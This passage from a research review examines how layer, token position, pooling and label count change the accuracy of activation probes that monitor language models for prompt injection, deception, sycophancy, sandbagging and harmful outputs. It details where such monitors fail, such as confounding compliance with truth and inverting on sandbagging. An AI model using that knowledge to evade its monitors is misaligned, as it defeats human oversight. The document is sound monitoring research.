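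| Average weighted by dataset size | 81.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% | 76.5% | 71.6% |
| Unweighted average | 80.6% | 80.9% | 81.4% | 79.0% | 76.1% |

At layer 31, moving the probe from the fifth-last to the last token lowers accuracy on LLMail by 42 points and raises it on HarmBench by 22. The average weighted by number of prompts falls by only 2.9 points, and the unweighted average rises slightly. LLMail contains just under a tenth of the prompts, and its drop alone lowers the weighted average by 4 points. The other 16 datasets together raise it by about 1 point, and accuracy improves on 11 of them.

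The estimated effects of layer and token position also depend on each other. At the fifth-last token, layer 27 scores 0.5 points higher than layer 31 on the weighted average, but at the last token it scores 2.4 points lower. On InjecAgent, moving to the last token lowers the score by 4 points at layer 31 and by 28 points at layer 27.

How much the layer matters also depends on the dataset. At the fifth-last token, HarmBench accuracy stays between 42.8% and 45.5% at all five layers tested. BIPIA accuracy is about 60% at layers 27 and 31, then drops to 14.2% at layer 25 and below 8% at layers 23 and 19. BIPIA accounts for most of the fall in the weighted average at earlier layers.

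The same cancellation appears in a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. Fomin compared layer 50 with layer 79, the final layer, and found weighted averages of 83.0% and 82.5%. But between those layers, accuracy rose from 28.7% to 64.8% on InjecAgent and fell from 59.5% to 42.1% on BIPIA.

These figures are accuracies at a fixed threshold of 0.5, so they may exaggerate how much information the probe gains or loses. LLMail and HarmBench contain only malicious prompts, so accuracy on them is the fraction that the probe catches. This fraction can drop sharply because all the scores have moved down, even if the attacks still score higher than harmless prompts. A different threshold would then recover much of the loss. BIPIA is 95% malicious, so an accuracy of 7.4% means the probe classified nearly every prompt as harmless.

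Fomin's AUROC results for token position come from a different kind of probe, whose inputs are sparse-autoencoder features. A sparse autoencoder converts an activation into a much longer vector in which nearly all the numbers are zero. Across datasets containing both malicious and harmless prompts, this probe's AUROC at layer 27 averaged 0.904 at the last token and 0.867 at the fifth-last. Position therefore affected ranking too, this time in favour of the last token. Fomin reports that probes on ordinary activations were less sensitive to position.

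The choice of test data can also determine whether layer and token position appear to matter. Fomin's layer-31 probe had an AUROC of 0.996 under ordinary cross-validation, in which every dataset supplies both training and test examples, but only 0.912 when tested on datasets left out of training. A better layer or token could barely improve on 0.996, so a comparison using ordinary cross-validation would tend to make all reasonable settings look alike.

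### Probe types and pooling rules together

Bajwa and Poesio tested five combinations of fitting method and pooling on Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted probes by difference of means and by logistic regression, each with last-token and mean pooling, and added a logistic-regression probe with attention pooling. They applied all five to deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false claim.

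For each behaviour, all five probes read the same layer out of 32, which was 12 for deception, 20 for high stakes and 19 for sycophancy. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that more complex behaviours become readable in later layers. The deception result supports this only weakly. Its cross-validated AUROC was at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20, so reading deception at layer 20 would have lowered it by less than 0.005.

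The table gives AUROC on test sets that differ from the training data. Two of these sets, AI Liar and Roleplaying, test deception. In AI Liar, the honest and deceptive versions contain the same answer and differ only in the situation the system prompt describes, while in Roleplaying the answers differ.

| Probe | AI Liar | Roleplaying | High stakes (real conversations) | Sycophancy (arithmetic) |
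|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, last token | 0.959 | 0.669 | 0.687 | 0.879 |
| Difference of means, mean pooling | 0.992 | 0.654 | 0.737 | 0.802 |
| Logistic regression, last token | 0.818 | 0.554 | 0.686 | 0.847 |
| Logistic regression, mean pooling | 0.974 | 0.706 | 0.774 | 0.825 |
| Logistic regression, attention pooling | 0.989 | 0.657 | 0.755 | 0.861 |

Which fitting method scores higher depends on the pooling. With the last token, the difference of means scores at least as high as logistic regression on all four test sets, but with mean pooling, logistic regression scores higher on three of them. Agarwal's finding that the way of building the direction matters more than pooling rests on averages over many pooling rules, which can hide this dependence.

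The effect of pooling also varies with the test set. Mean pooling beats the last token by 0.046 on average across both fitting methods and all four sets, but the individual gaps range from −0.077 (difference of means on sycophancy) to +0.156 (logistic regression on AI Liar).

ANOVA on the 16 scores from the first four rows shows how a small average effect can coexist with larger interactions.

| Source of variation | Share of variance |
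|---|---|
| Test set | 82.9% |
| Pooling | 3.5% |
| Fitting method | 1.0% |
| Interactions that involve pooling | 10.3% |
| Interaction of fitting method and test set | 2.2% |

The 3.5% understates how much pooling matters, because pooling's interactions with the test set and the fitting method explain three times as much. Some of this interaction is noise, especially on AI Liar, which has only 54 examples and where the 95% interval for the last-token logistic regression runs from 0.70 to 0.93. But the better pooling method also differs among the other three sets, which have between 742 and 2,984 examples.

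How the data was built explains part of the disagreement. In the sycophancy data, the sycophantic and candid replies follow the same template and usually differ only in the final word or number. The last token comes just after that difference, while averaging over tokens dilutes it with the words the replies share. An attention probe can learn to concentrate on the answer, and in one example it gave 38% of its weight to the answer token. Whether the stakes are high depends on the whole conversation, so probes that read every token are better at detecting high stakes.

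A mismatch between training and test tokens may explain why last-token logistic regression does so badly on deception, where its AUROC falls from 0.996 on held-out training-style data to 0.554 on Roleplaying. Bajwa and Poesio cut the last five words from each training reply but left the test replies complete, so the probe was trained on mid-sentence tokens and tested on tokens at the end of a sentence. Mean pooling reduces the mismatch because most of the tokens it averages are mid-sentence in both training and test replies. The mismatch can't be the only cause, because it also applied to the difference-of-means probe, whose AUROC fell less.

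Because the experiment uses only one layer per behaviour, it can't show whether the effect of pooling depends on the layer. Fomin varies layer and token together, but only for two template tokens.

### The number of training labels

The best readout setting can also change as the training set grows. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) varies the number of labelled examples from 32 to a million. Wu and Wei built six datasets, covering truth, sycophancy, policy violations, harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injection, and trained probes on 20 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters.

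They built these datasets because existing ones were too small or too easy. On 14 publicly available safety datasets, a classifier that only counted words and word pairs reached an AUROC of 0.70 or more. On half of them, a probe on Qwen2.5 7B reached at least 0.90 with 32 labels. In the new datasets, the two examples in a pair share most of their text. For example, two statements about a soldier differ only in whether they give the right branch of the military.

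Wu and Wei compared two kinds of probe.

- The last-token probe is a logistic regression on one template token at one layer. They tried layers at 40%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 100% of the model's depth (eight depths for Gemma 4) and chose one separately for each random seed.
- The all-layer probe, a design from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++, joins the activations of every layer into one long vector and scores every token. It smooths the token scores with a moving average and takes the maximum.

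For Qwen2.5 7B, the last-token probe has 3,584 weights and the all-layer probe has 100,352. The all-layer probe has access to more information but needs more data to use it.

They measured a probe's error as E = 1 − AUROC and found that it falls from 0.5 towards a floor as labels are added. For D labels and a model with N billion parameters, they fitted

E = F + (0.5 − F) · B^g / (B^g + (D√N)^g)

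where F is the floor for that model. B and g are constants for a given probe type, model family and task. When D√N equals B, the error has covered half the distance to its floor. On the truth dataset with Qwen2.5 models, B is about 3,400 and g is 1 for the all-layer probe. For the last-token probe, B is about 300 and g is 0.61. A 32-billion-parameter model therefore needs about 600 labels to cover half the distance with the all-layer probe, but only about 55 with the last-token probe.

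Wu and Wei predict floors of 0.065 and 0.077 for the two probes on this model. Putting these values into the formula gives the following AUROCs.

| Labels | Last-token probe | All-layer probe |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| 10,000 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

These values come from fitted curves, which typically differ from the measured errors by 0.025–0.030, and by 0.115 in the worst case for the all-layer probe. The crossing is well supported for this model, because in the measurements the last-token probe was better up to about 9,100 labels and the all-layer probe was better beyond that. Wu and Wei had predicted a crossing at 9,300 labels from the smaller Qwen2.5 models alone.

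How much the readout matters relative to other choices therefore depends on the amount of data. The fitted gap between the two probes is about 0.19 with 100 labels and about 0.01 with a million. Model size has a much larger effect at a million labels, where the all-layer probe's AUROC rises from 0.82 on the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 0.94 on the largest.

The crossing point varies by model and task. Wu and Wei drew 200 random combinations of model, dataset and number of labels. Always choosing the all-layer probe gave the better result, or one within 0.005 of it, in 61% of them. That share rose to 68% when they switched from the last-token probe to the all-layer probe at 10,000 labels, and to 82% when they chose between the probes using laws fitted to smaller models.

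The two probes differ in layers, tokens, pooling and training method all at once, so the comparison doesn't show which of these causes the crossing. It does show that results from small training sets may not hold for larger ones. Natarajan and colleagues trained each probe on about 200 facts, and Bajwa and Poesio trained their deception probes on fewer than 500 examples. At those sizes, a simple readout may outperform a richer one that would do better with more data.

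## Cases in which the choice changed the finding

The variance analysis and the other experiments that compared several choices estimate how much the readout setting matters on average. A single case is enough to show that the setting can reverse a conclusion. The cases in this section don't show how common reversals are, because researchers are more likely to write up a result that flips than one that stays the same at every setting. They involve the layer, the token position, the pooling and, in one instance, a rounding error that looked like an effect of pooling.

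### Two lie detectors, each at two layers

Role-play is a hard test for lie detectors because a model playing a flat-earther denies things it affirms as the default assistant. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked three models 1,486 yes-or-no questions. Each model answered every question twice, once as the default assistant and once as one of 15 personas whose beliefs contradict the facts. An answer counted as a lie if it contradicted the model's answer as the default assistant, even if it suited the persona.

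They retrained a range of probes from earlier work and ran five tests on each. A high AUROC here means the probe rates true answers as more truthful than false ones.

- On-policy. Each answer stays with the prompt that produced it. Every false answer therefore follows a persona prompt, and a probe can succeed by recognising the prompt.
- Shared persona. Both answers follow the persona prompt, so the prompt no longer gives the label away.
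- Likelihood. A series of example rounds that award points for wrong answers makes the false answer the likelier one.
- Persona belief. The prompt describes a character who privately believes something false, such as 7 × 6 = 13, and leaves the model free to agree or disagree.
- Compliance. The prompt demands a format, such as square brackets. The true answer breaks the format and the false one keeps to it.

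The last three tests check whether a probe relies on confounders, which are features that may correlate with truth in its training data. In each test, one confounder is negatively correlated with truth, so a probe that relies on it scores below 0.5.

To choose a layer, von Klinski and colleagues held out part of each probe's training data and took the layer with the highest AUROC on it, or the earliest such layer if several tied. For most probes on Llama 3.3 70B, this gave layers 18–34 of 80, counting from zero. For two probes designed by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, it gave layers 4 and 5. The researchers instead used the layers that scored highest for these two probes on a separate role-play dataset, as the probes' designers had done, which gave layers 22 and 36.

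The first probe, here called the instruction probe, is the design that Natarajan and colleagues built on. It uses the same facts stated under an honest and a dishonest instruction, and it uses the activations on every token of the fact except the last five. The second, the self-description probe, uses a single question, whether the model is being deceptive, and takes the difference between the activations for "Yes" and "No". The table gives the AUROC of both probes at both layers.

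| Probe and layer | On-policy | Shared persona | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction, layer 4 | 0.645 | 0.472 | 0.493 | 0.551 | 0.520 |
| Instruction, layer 22 | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Self-description, layer 5 | 0.470 | 0.474 | 0.409 | 0.292 | 0.505 |
| Self-description, layer 36 | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |

Moving the instruction probe from layer 4 to layer 22 makes it much better on the on-policy answers and much worse on the compliance test, where its AUROC falls from 0.520 to 0.170. The test has 200 true and 200 false answers, so an AUROC at chance has a standard error of about 0.03, and the layer 4 score is indistinguishable from chance. At layer 22, the probe scores the false, correctly formatted answer higher than the true one in 83% of pairs. The choice of layer therefore changes which confounder the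 probe tracks as well as how accurate it is.

The choice of layer affects one of the study's main findings. At the layers used for the main results, every earlier probe falls below chance on the compliance test except the self-description probe, whose scores run in the opposite direction. Von Klinski and colleagues take the below-chance scores as a sign that these probes confuse truth with compliance. At layers 4 and 5, both of the Goldowsky-Dill probes in the table would have scored about 0.5 because they detect very little there, and a reader might have thought them immune to the confounder.

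The instruction probe fails the shared-persona test at both layers, probably for different reasons. Layer 4 contains little signal. At layer 22, the probe seems to track compliance with instructions, and in this test the false answer is the one that follows the persona prompt.

The link with compliance seems to come from the training data. All the training facts are true, so stating one obeys an instruction to be honest and disobeys an instruction to be dishonest. The label "honest" therefore coincides with "followed the instruction" in every training example, and a probe that detects compliance can classify them all correctly.

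### How an easy training task selects a useless layer

The same training data probably explains why the selection rule chose layer 4, although von Klinski and colleagues did not test this. Since the replies are identical, the two classes differ only in the instruction. Within a few layers, attention can copy information about the word "honest" or "dishonest" to the reply's tokens. A probe can use that information to separate the classes without detecting whether the reply is true.

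Suppose the validation AUROC is 1 at every layer from 4 to 79. The validation results then don't show whether the probe at a given layer detects only the instruction's wording or something closer to lying, and the earliest layer is chosen only because of the tie-break rule. Holding out examples doesn't help, however many there are, because they contain the same shortcut as the training examples.

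For the self-description probe, the arithmetic is simpler still. If w = h(Yes) − h(No), then

w·h(Yes) − w·h(No) = w·w

which is positive wherever the two vectors differ. The probe separates its only training pair at every layer, including the embeddings, whatever "Yes" and "No" have to do with deception. But this doesn't fully explain the choice of layer 5. A single pair leaves nothing to hold out, so it is unclear what the validation score measured. Another probe built from a single pair, based on the question "Are you a helpful AI?", got layer 32 from the same rule.

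A different tie-break, such as taking the middle of the tied layers, would have avoided layers 4 and 5 but would have had no more basis in the data. Selection data can rank the layers only if it is hard enough for their scores to differ, as they presumably did on the role-play dataset. Selecting the layer on role-play makes the comparison with the other probes slightly uneven, since role-play resembles the persona tests more closely than simple facts do. Von Klinski and colleagues describe this as an advantage for the two probes. The later layer helps the instruction probe on the on-policy and persona-belief tests but lowers its scores on the other three.

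The self-description probe also shows that the sign of a probe can be as uncertain as its layer. Its designers had reversed the intuitive direction because of their own experimental results. Changing the sign of every score turns an AUROC of A into 1 − A, so the five results at layer 36 would become 0.804, 0.345, 0.357, 1.000 and 0.044. With that sign, the probe resembles several of the others, with a good on-policy score, a poor score with a shared persona and an almost complete failure on compliance. Its 0.956 on the compliance test is therefore not evidence that it resists the confounder.

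The comparison has only two layers per probe, so it doesn't show at what depth the probe starts to follow compliance. It also covers only Llama. On the compliance test, the instruction probe scored 0.074 on Gemma 3 27B and 0.285 on Gemma 4 31B. These scores support the finding for the layers chosen in those models, but not the contrast with early layers.

### The last token of a statement or the end-of-turn token

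In the same study, the token position changed the result. Von Klinski and colleagues started with a probe trained on simple true and false statements about cities and Spanish translations, a design introduced by Marks and Tegmark. This probe reads the last token of the statement, and its training text has no chat template. They then improved the probe in three steps and repeated the five tests on Llama 3.3 70B after each step.

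| Version of the probe | On-policy | Shared persona | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the statement | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| End-of-turn token | 0.900 | 0.898 | 0.923 | 0.465 | 0.164 |
| End-of-turn token, chat format in training | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| The same, plus instructions to answer wrongly | 0.981 | 0.975 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

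Reading the end-of-turn token instead of the last token raises AUROC by 0.27 on the on-policy answers and by 0.29 with a shared persona. A researcher who tried only one of these positions would conclude that a probe trained on plain facts recognises falsehoods told in character either barely (last token) or rather well (end-of-turn token).

Changing the token barely affects the score on the compliance test, which stays far below chance. The fourth version fixes this by adding yes-or-no questions to the training data. For example, the model is told always to answer "No" to a question whose correct answer is "Yes". Answering truthfully then means disobeying the instruction, so the probe can no longer use compliance as a substitute for truth. Von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge that the perfect scores on the confounder tests are unsurprising, because they designed the training data to remove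 these confounders. The rise on the shared-persona test, from 0.885 to 0.975, is better evidence that the new data helped.

The benefit of the end-of-turn token on Llama may not extend to other models. On Gemma 3 27B, the last-token probe in the first row scored 0.840 on-policy and 0.823 with a shared persona, while the end-of-turn probe in the third row scored 0.735 and 0.668. On Gemma 4 31B, the shared-persona scores were 0.626 for the last-token probe and 0.215 for the end-of-turn probe. The two probes also differ in whether their training text had a chat format, so the token may not be the cause of these gaps. On Llama, however, the chat format made little difference to the persona scores.

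### From role-play to sandbagging

A probe can also rank examples in reverse on new data, and whether it does so can depend on the pooling. In work posted online in September 2026, one researcher tested this with datasets that Apollo Research, an AI-safety organisation, had released with the Goldowsky-Dill probes. The probes were trained to recognise deception in role-play dialogues and tested on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately gives wrong answers to appear less capable. On five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, AUROC was between 0.157 and 0.273, so all five probes tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than sandbagged ones.

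The probes had averaged activations over the whole response. The role-play data consists of free dialogue, while the sandbagging data consists of multiple-choice answers with reasoning and XML-style tags. The researcher suspected that averaging made the probes sensitive to this difference in format. To test this, the follow-up experiment replaced each sandbagging response with a fixed sentence that stated only the chosen answer, and it compared two kinds of pooling.

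The experiment had an exploratory stage and a confirmation stage.

1. The researcher explored the effect on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Removing the tags alone did not meaningfully help. The fixed sentence raised AUROC under whole-response pooling on Llama but had almost no effect on Gemma. A selection rule applied to the Llama results chose the last four tokens of the response as the alternative to the whole response.
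2. The researcher then froze the protocol and the main measure. This measure was the change in AUROC caused by the fixed sentence under whole-response pooling, minus the same change under last-four-token pooling.
3. The confirmation test used Llama 3.2 3B, which had played no part in the first stage. For each pooling rule, the researcher fitted a separate logistic regression to 287 role-play examples and tested it on 912 sandbagging examples. The probes read a layer at 27.5% of the model's depth.

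Freezing the protocol prevents selection bias from choosing the number of tokens, or the comparison to report, after seeing the confirmation results.

| Pooling | Original response | Fixed sentence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

The two changes differ by 0.400, with a 95% interval from 0.350 to 0.448. The researcher calculated the interval by resampling the 912 examples 10,000 times, each time using the same resampled examples for all four AUROCs.

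In the first column, the probe ranks the original sandbagging responses strongly in the wrong direction with whole-response pooling, but slightly better than chance with the last four tokens. The choice of pooling rule therefore changes whether a role-play probe appears to invert on sandbagging, even with the same model, layer and datasets. Replacing the response with the fixed sentence raises the score under whole-response pooling and lowers it under last-four-token pooling. Both scores are then below chance, and none of the four scores is good enough for a useful detector.

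The researcher later found a coding error that affected role-play training examples beginning partway through the assistant's reply. The code had started a new assistant message instead of continuing the reply, which could have changed the activations used to train the probes. With the code corrected, the fixed sentence raised whole-response AUROC from 0.218 to 0.419 and lowered last-four-token AUROC from 0.570 to 0.376. These changes differed by 0.395, so the error had little to do with the result. This check came after the main analysis and did not replace it.

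The experiment doesn't show that format caused the original reversal, because the fixed sentence removes the reasoning along with the format. That reasoning was the basis for labelling a response as sandbagging, so the fixed sentence may no longer express any deception, even though it keeps the old label. Since the new responses differ only in the chosen answer, any remaining difference in scores must come from that answer or from information that attention has brought in from the prompt.

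Another possible explanation is the position of the answer. The answer always comes near the end of the fixed sentence, so the last four tokens include it or are close to it, while the last four tokens of an original response may belong to a closing tag. The researcher did not vary the sentence's length, its wording or the position of the answer.

Several other limits come from the data and the probes:

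- The original questions come from several sources, and a score based only on the source separates the labels with an AUROC of 0.946. The opposite changes also appeared within each source, but one source had only 21 deceptive examples and another only 29 honest ones.
- The interval treats the fitted probes as fixed. It doesn't include the variation that would come from training them on different role-play examples.
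- The comparison changes the pooling in training and testing together. Testing each fitted probe with both pooling rules would be needed to separate the two effects.
- Llama 3.2 3B was new to the follow-up but had been one of the five models in the earlier tests. It also belongs to the same family as the exploratory model on which the effect first appeared.
- Llama 3.3 70B wrote all the responses. The smaller models only processed the text, so the probes did not read the activations of a model that was itself sandbagging.

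The researcher also points out that the set-up does not replicate the Goldowsky-Dill probes. It averages over reasoning that the original configuration excluded from its scores, and an earlier control test reached 0.9365, below the researcher's own threshold of 0.94. The result is good evidence that pooling and response format interact strongly in this set-up. However, the fixed sentence had almost no effect on Gemma under whole-response pooling, which is a reason not to expect the same pattern elsewhere.

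### A rounding error that looked like an effect of pooling

Arithmetic can also produce an apparent effect of pooling. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The probes used activations from the prompt and the reasoning to predict whether the final response would be harmful.

The first version of the paper compared three ways of reading these tokens on four models, with four kinds of training data. Averaging the 16 results for each method gives an AUROC of 0.94 for maximum pooling, 0.53 for the last token and 0.48 for average pooling. The paper concluded that maximum pooling was essential, and suggested that averaging dilutes the signal because only a few tokens carry it.

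The low scores for average pooling came from a rounding error, though the earlier explanation was plausible given the results of Kramár and colleagues on very long prompts. In the revised version, average pooling scores 0.913, maximum pooling 0.925 and the last token 0.720. The gap between average and maximum pooling shrank from about 0.46 to 0.012. The revision averages over three more models, but that can't account for a change of this size.

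The average-pooling and last-token probes used a Gaussian discriminant classifier at each layer. This method computes one score for each class and compares them. If both classes have the same covariance matrix Σ, the score for class c is

g(c) = μ(c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ h − ½ μ(c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ(c) + log π(c)

where h is the pooled activation, μ(c) is the average activation of the class and π(c) is the share of examples in it. The middle term doesn't depend on h. It is half the squared Mahalanobis length of μ(c), meaning its length measured relative to the spread of the data. Chrabąszcz and colleagues report that this kind of term was between about 1,000 and 10,000, while the difference between the two class scores, which determines the prediction, was about 1.

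The calculation used bfloat16, a number format that saves memory by storing only eight significant binary digits. It can represent only multiples of 8 between 1,024 and 2,048, and only multiples of 16 between 2,048 and 4,096. The paper gives the gap between representable numbers as 8–16, but near 10,000 the gap is 64.

Suppose a harmful response has class scores of 2,003 for "harmful" and 2,000 for "harmless", a difference of 3. A harmless response has scores of 2,004.5 and 2,003.5, a difference of 1, so it correctly ranks lower. In bfloat16, values in this range are 8 apart, so the first pair rounds to 2,000 and 2,000, and the second to 2,008 and 2,000. The differences become 0 and 8, and the harmless response ranks higher. At this spacing, the ranking depends mostly on whether each score rounds up or down.

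The corrected version uses float32, which has 24 significant binary digits. Its gap at 2,000 is about 0.0001, far too small to matter here. Subtracting the formulas for the two classes before doing the calculation should also have reduced the error. The result is

g(1) − g(0) = (μ(1) − μ(0))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ h + constant

which is the corrected difference of means described by Marks and Tegmark. In exact arithmetic it gives the same answer, but it no longer requires subtracting two large, nearly equal numbers that the computer has already rounded.

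Some average-pooling scores in the original results were far below chance, including an AUROC of 0.316 with a standard error of 0.026, which was a reason to check the code. If averaging had only diluted a few strong tokens, AUROC should have fallen towards 0.5 but not below it. Rounding can push it lower because the same input always produces the same error, and these errors may be related to the label through something like text length. Scores below 0.5 can also have other causes, as in the sandbagging tests, so they did not prove there was a mistake.

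Even the corrected figures don't isolate the effect of pooling, because the maximum-pooling probe uses a different classifier. It passes each token's activation through a small neural network, takes the maximum of each coordinate and combines the results from many layers. The rounding error did not affect this probe. The remaining lead of 0.012 could come from the pooling, the neural network or both.

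Chrabąszcz and colleagues report a cleaner comparison, in which they replaced the maximum with attention pooling and kept the rest of the neural-network probe the same. They trained the probes on WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful and harmless conversations, and tested them on its test set and on a second collection, Aegis.

| Model | WildGuardMix, maximum | WildGuardMix, attention | Aegis, maximum | Aegis, attention |
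|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.966 | 0.963 | 0.875 | 0.870 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.945 | 0.940 | 0.801 | 0.800 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.959 | 0.919 | 0.725 | 0.471 |
| R1-Llama 8B | 0.940 | 0.942 | 0.733 | 0.791 |

The choice of pooling hardly matters on two of the models. On Qwen3 14B, attention pooling lowers a moderately useful probe's score on Aegis to slightly below chance, while on R1-Llama 8B it raises the score by 0.058. Validation loss did not predict the drop on Qwen3 14B, where the attention probe had the best validation loss of the four. A study of only one of these models could have reached a different conclusion about which pooling rule transfers better.

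The revision also reversed a result about how to use the scores from successive tokens. The maximum-pooling probe can produce a new score after every token, based on all the tokens so far. One can use only the final score, or train a second classifier on features of the whole sequence of scores, such as its slope and how much it fluctuates. In an earlier draft, the second method appeared to transfer better between the GSM8K and MATH sets of mathematics problems. For that comparison, the researchers had cross-validated the second classifier on the evaluation data and reported the best of three classifiers each time.

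When the second classifier was trained without any data from the evaluation set, it no longer beat the final score on any of the five Qwen and Llama models, and on GSM8K it was substantially worse. It did improve AUROC on GSM8K by 24 and 57 points for the two Gemma models, where the final score alone was especially poor.

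## What published studies report about their choices

No published study appears to have counted how often probing papers state how they chose the layer and token position, justify those choices in advance, or compare them with alternatives. The closest is an audit of five papers on sparse autoencoders, a related tool.

The two tables below cover 14 probe studies from 2025 and 2026. The studies are a convenience sample, so the counts may not hold for the field as a whole. Nine appeared in earlier sections, several because they compared layers or tokens, so the sample probably overstates how careful probe research is. The other five used probes for a range of purposes.

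- *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tests how well truth probes trained in one domain work in others.
- Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained a model to add a section sign (§) to its answer when it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. They then checked whether probes could predict the sign.
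- Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, added a vector to a model's activations during one of nine sentences. They compared how often a probe and the model itself could identify the sentence.
- Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, trained probes to detect conflicts between the software tool a model tends to call and the tools it has available.
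- Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, trained probes to detect misleading reports by AI agents doing everyday tasks in email, shopping and other applications.

The first table shows how each study settled on a layer.

| Study | Layer | How chosen | Separate from test data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKenzie and colleagues | 31 | Cross-validation on the training data | Yes |
| Bajwa and Poesio | 12, 19 or 20 of 32, by behaviour | Cross-validation, using difference-of-means probes | Yes |
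| Fujikawa and Sato | Median 14 of 32, 18 of 40 and 36 of 80 | Best validation AUROC among every second layer, for each detector | Yes |
| Mrykhin and Malykh | Varies by model, dataset and token | Best score on 1,000 validation examples | Yes |
| von Klinski and colleagues | 18–36 of 80 on Llama, by probe | Best AUROC on held-out training data, or on role-play data for two probes | Yes |
| Qi and colleagues | 59–73% of depth, by model and type of conflict | Earliest layer within 0.2 points of the best validation accuracy, out of all layers | Yes |
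| Donnelly and colleagues | 2–63 (numbered 0–63), by probe and token | Best AUROC on the base model, then frozen | Yes |
| Rubin and colleagues | 24 of 64 | Fixed after a sweep of every fourth layer | Not for the main setting |
| Sadeghi and Becker | About 44% of depth | Same relative depth in each model, supported by a sweep | Checked on separate splits |
| Gilg and colleagues | One of the mid-to-late layers | Best held-out correlation | Separate from training data |
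| *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* | Best layer for each model | Best average AUROC across domains | Reports the best layer |
| Natarajan and colleagues | 20, 25 and 31 of 42 on Gemma; not stated for Llama | Swept, then held constant | Unclear |
| Kramár and colleagues | From the middle of the model; index not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Zhang and colleagues | 27 | Not stated | Not stated |

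Twelve of the 14 studies explain how they chose a layer, and all twelve compared several layers. Only seven clearly chose the layer on data separate from the test data. The comparisons nearly always used probe scores alone, though Sadeghi and Becker also measured how strongly a direction at each layer steers the model.

The second table covers the tokens.

| Study | Tokens used | Alternatives compared |
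|---|---|---|
| McKenzie and colleagues | Whole text, with attention pooling | Several kinds of pooling |
| Bajwa and Poesio | For deception, the opening words of the reply | Last token, mean and attention pooling |
| Fujikawa and Sato | One token or the whole answer, by detector | Seven detectors |
| Mrykhin and Malykh | Just before the answer, or its second-last token | Both positions reported |
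| von Klinski and colleagues | Different for each probe | For their own probe, the statement's last token and the end-of-turn token |
| Qi and colleagues | Last input token | None described |
| Donnelly and colleagues | 11 positions, from the user's message to the response | All positions reported |
| Rubin and colleagues | Last prompt token | None for the main result |
| Sadeghi and Becker | Last token | Mean and maximum |
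| Gilg and colleagues | End-of-turn token for Gemma, newline for Qwen | Four positions on Gemma, three on Qwen |
| *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* | Average over tokens | Last token, and every token separately |
| Natarajan and colleagues | Average over selected reply tokens | Five selections |
| Kramár and colleagues | Whole prompt, pooled | Mean, maximum, attention and windowed pooling |
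| Zhang and colleagues | The assistant's text, with the maximum | None described |

Eleven studies compared at least two token rules or kinds of pooling. Fewer studies justified a choice before comparing any scores. Bajwa and Poesio argued for excluding the system message because it names the behaviour their probe should detect. Rubin and colleagues used the last prompt token because the model gives its answer there.

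Fujikawa and Sato, Mrykhin and Malykh, Gilg and colleagues, and Donnelly and colleagues looked for the best layer separately for each token position or detector. Von Klinski and colleagues chose a layer for each of their ten probes, and Qi and colleagues chose one for each type of conflict. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, by contrast, first used logistic regression on averaged activations to choose five layers. It then compared three fitting methods and three token rules at those layers, for a total of 45 combinations before counting whether to rescale the activations. Logistic regression on averaged activations performed best, which is less surprising because it had also been used to choose the layers.

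### Layers without a reason, and layers borrowed from elsewhere

Zhang and colleagues fed transcripts of other companies' models into GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model, and read its activations at layer 27. They adapted the method from a 2026 paper by Zhou and colleagues but don't say whether they also took the choice of layer from that paper. A reader can't tell whether they tried only layer 27 or chose it because it gave the best results of many.

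The main result would probably hold however the layer was chosen. The probe for explicit false claims had an AUROC of 0.979 on 37 positive and 295 negative transcripts, which implies a standard error of about 0.017. Picking the best of 40 equally good layers whose errors had a correlation of 0.9 would have raised the AUROC by only about 0.01. The lack of a stated reason for the choice matters more to someone who wants to build a similar probe on another model.

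A layer number alone is also a poor guide for a different probe on the same model. Von Klinski and colleagues list the layers they used for ten probes on Llama 3.3 70B. Five are at layers 18–22, and the other five are at layers 31–36. The probes differ in their training data and token rules, so a reader needs those details to make use of the layer number. They also state that the numbering starts at zero, which a reader couldn't tell from "layer 27" alone.

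A researcher can avoid searching for the best layer by borrowing a relative depth from earlier work. Donnelly and colleagues did this for the Jacobian lens, a method that estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce. The lens requires a choice of layer even though it isn't a trained probe. Gurnee and colleagues had found that the useful range was 38–92% of depth. The lens had 63 layers available, so Donnelly and colleagues averaged over layers 24 to 58.

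This choice avoids selection bias, but it relies on the useful range being at the same relative depth in the new model. A small error in locating that range is harmless when averaging over 35 layers, but it could affect the results of a probe that reads only one.

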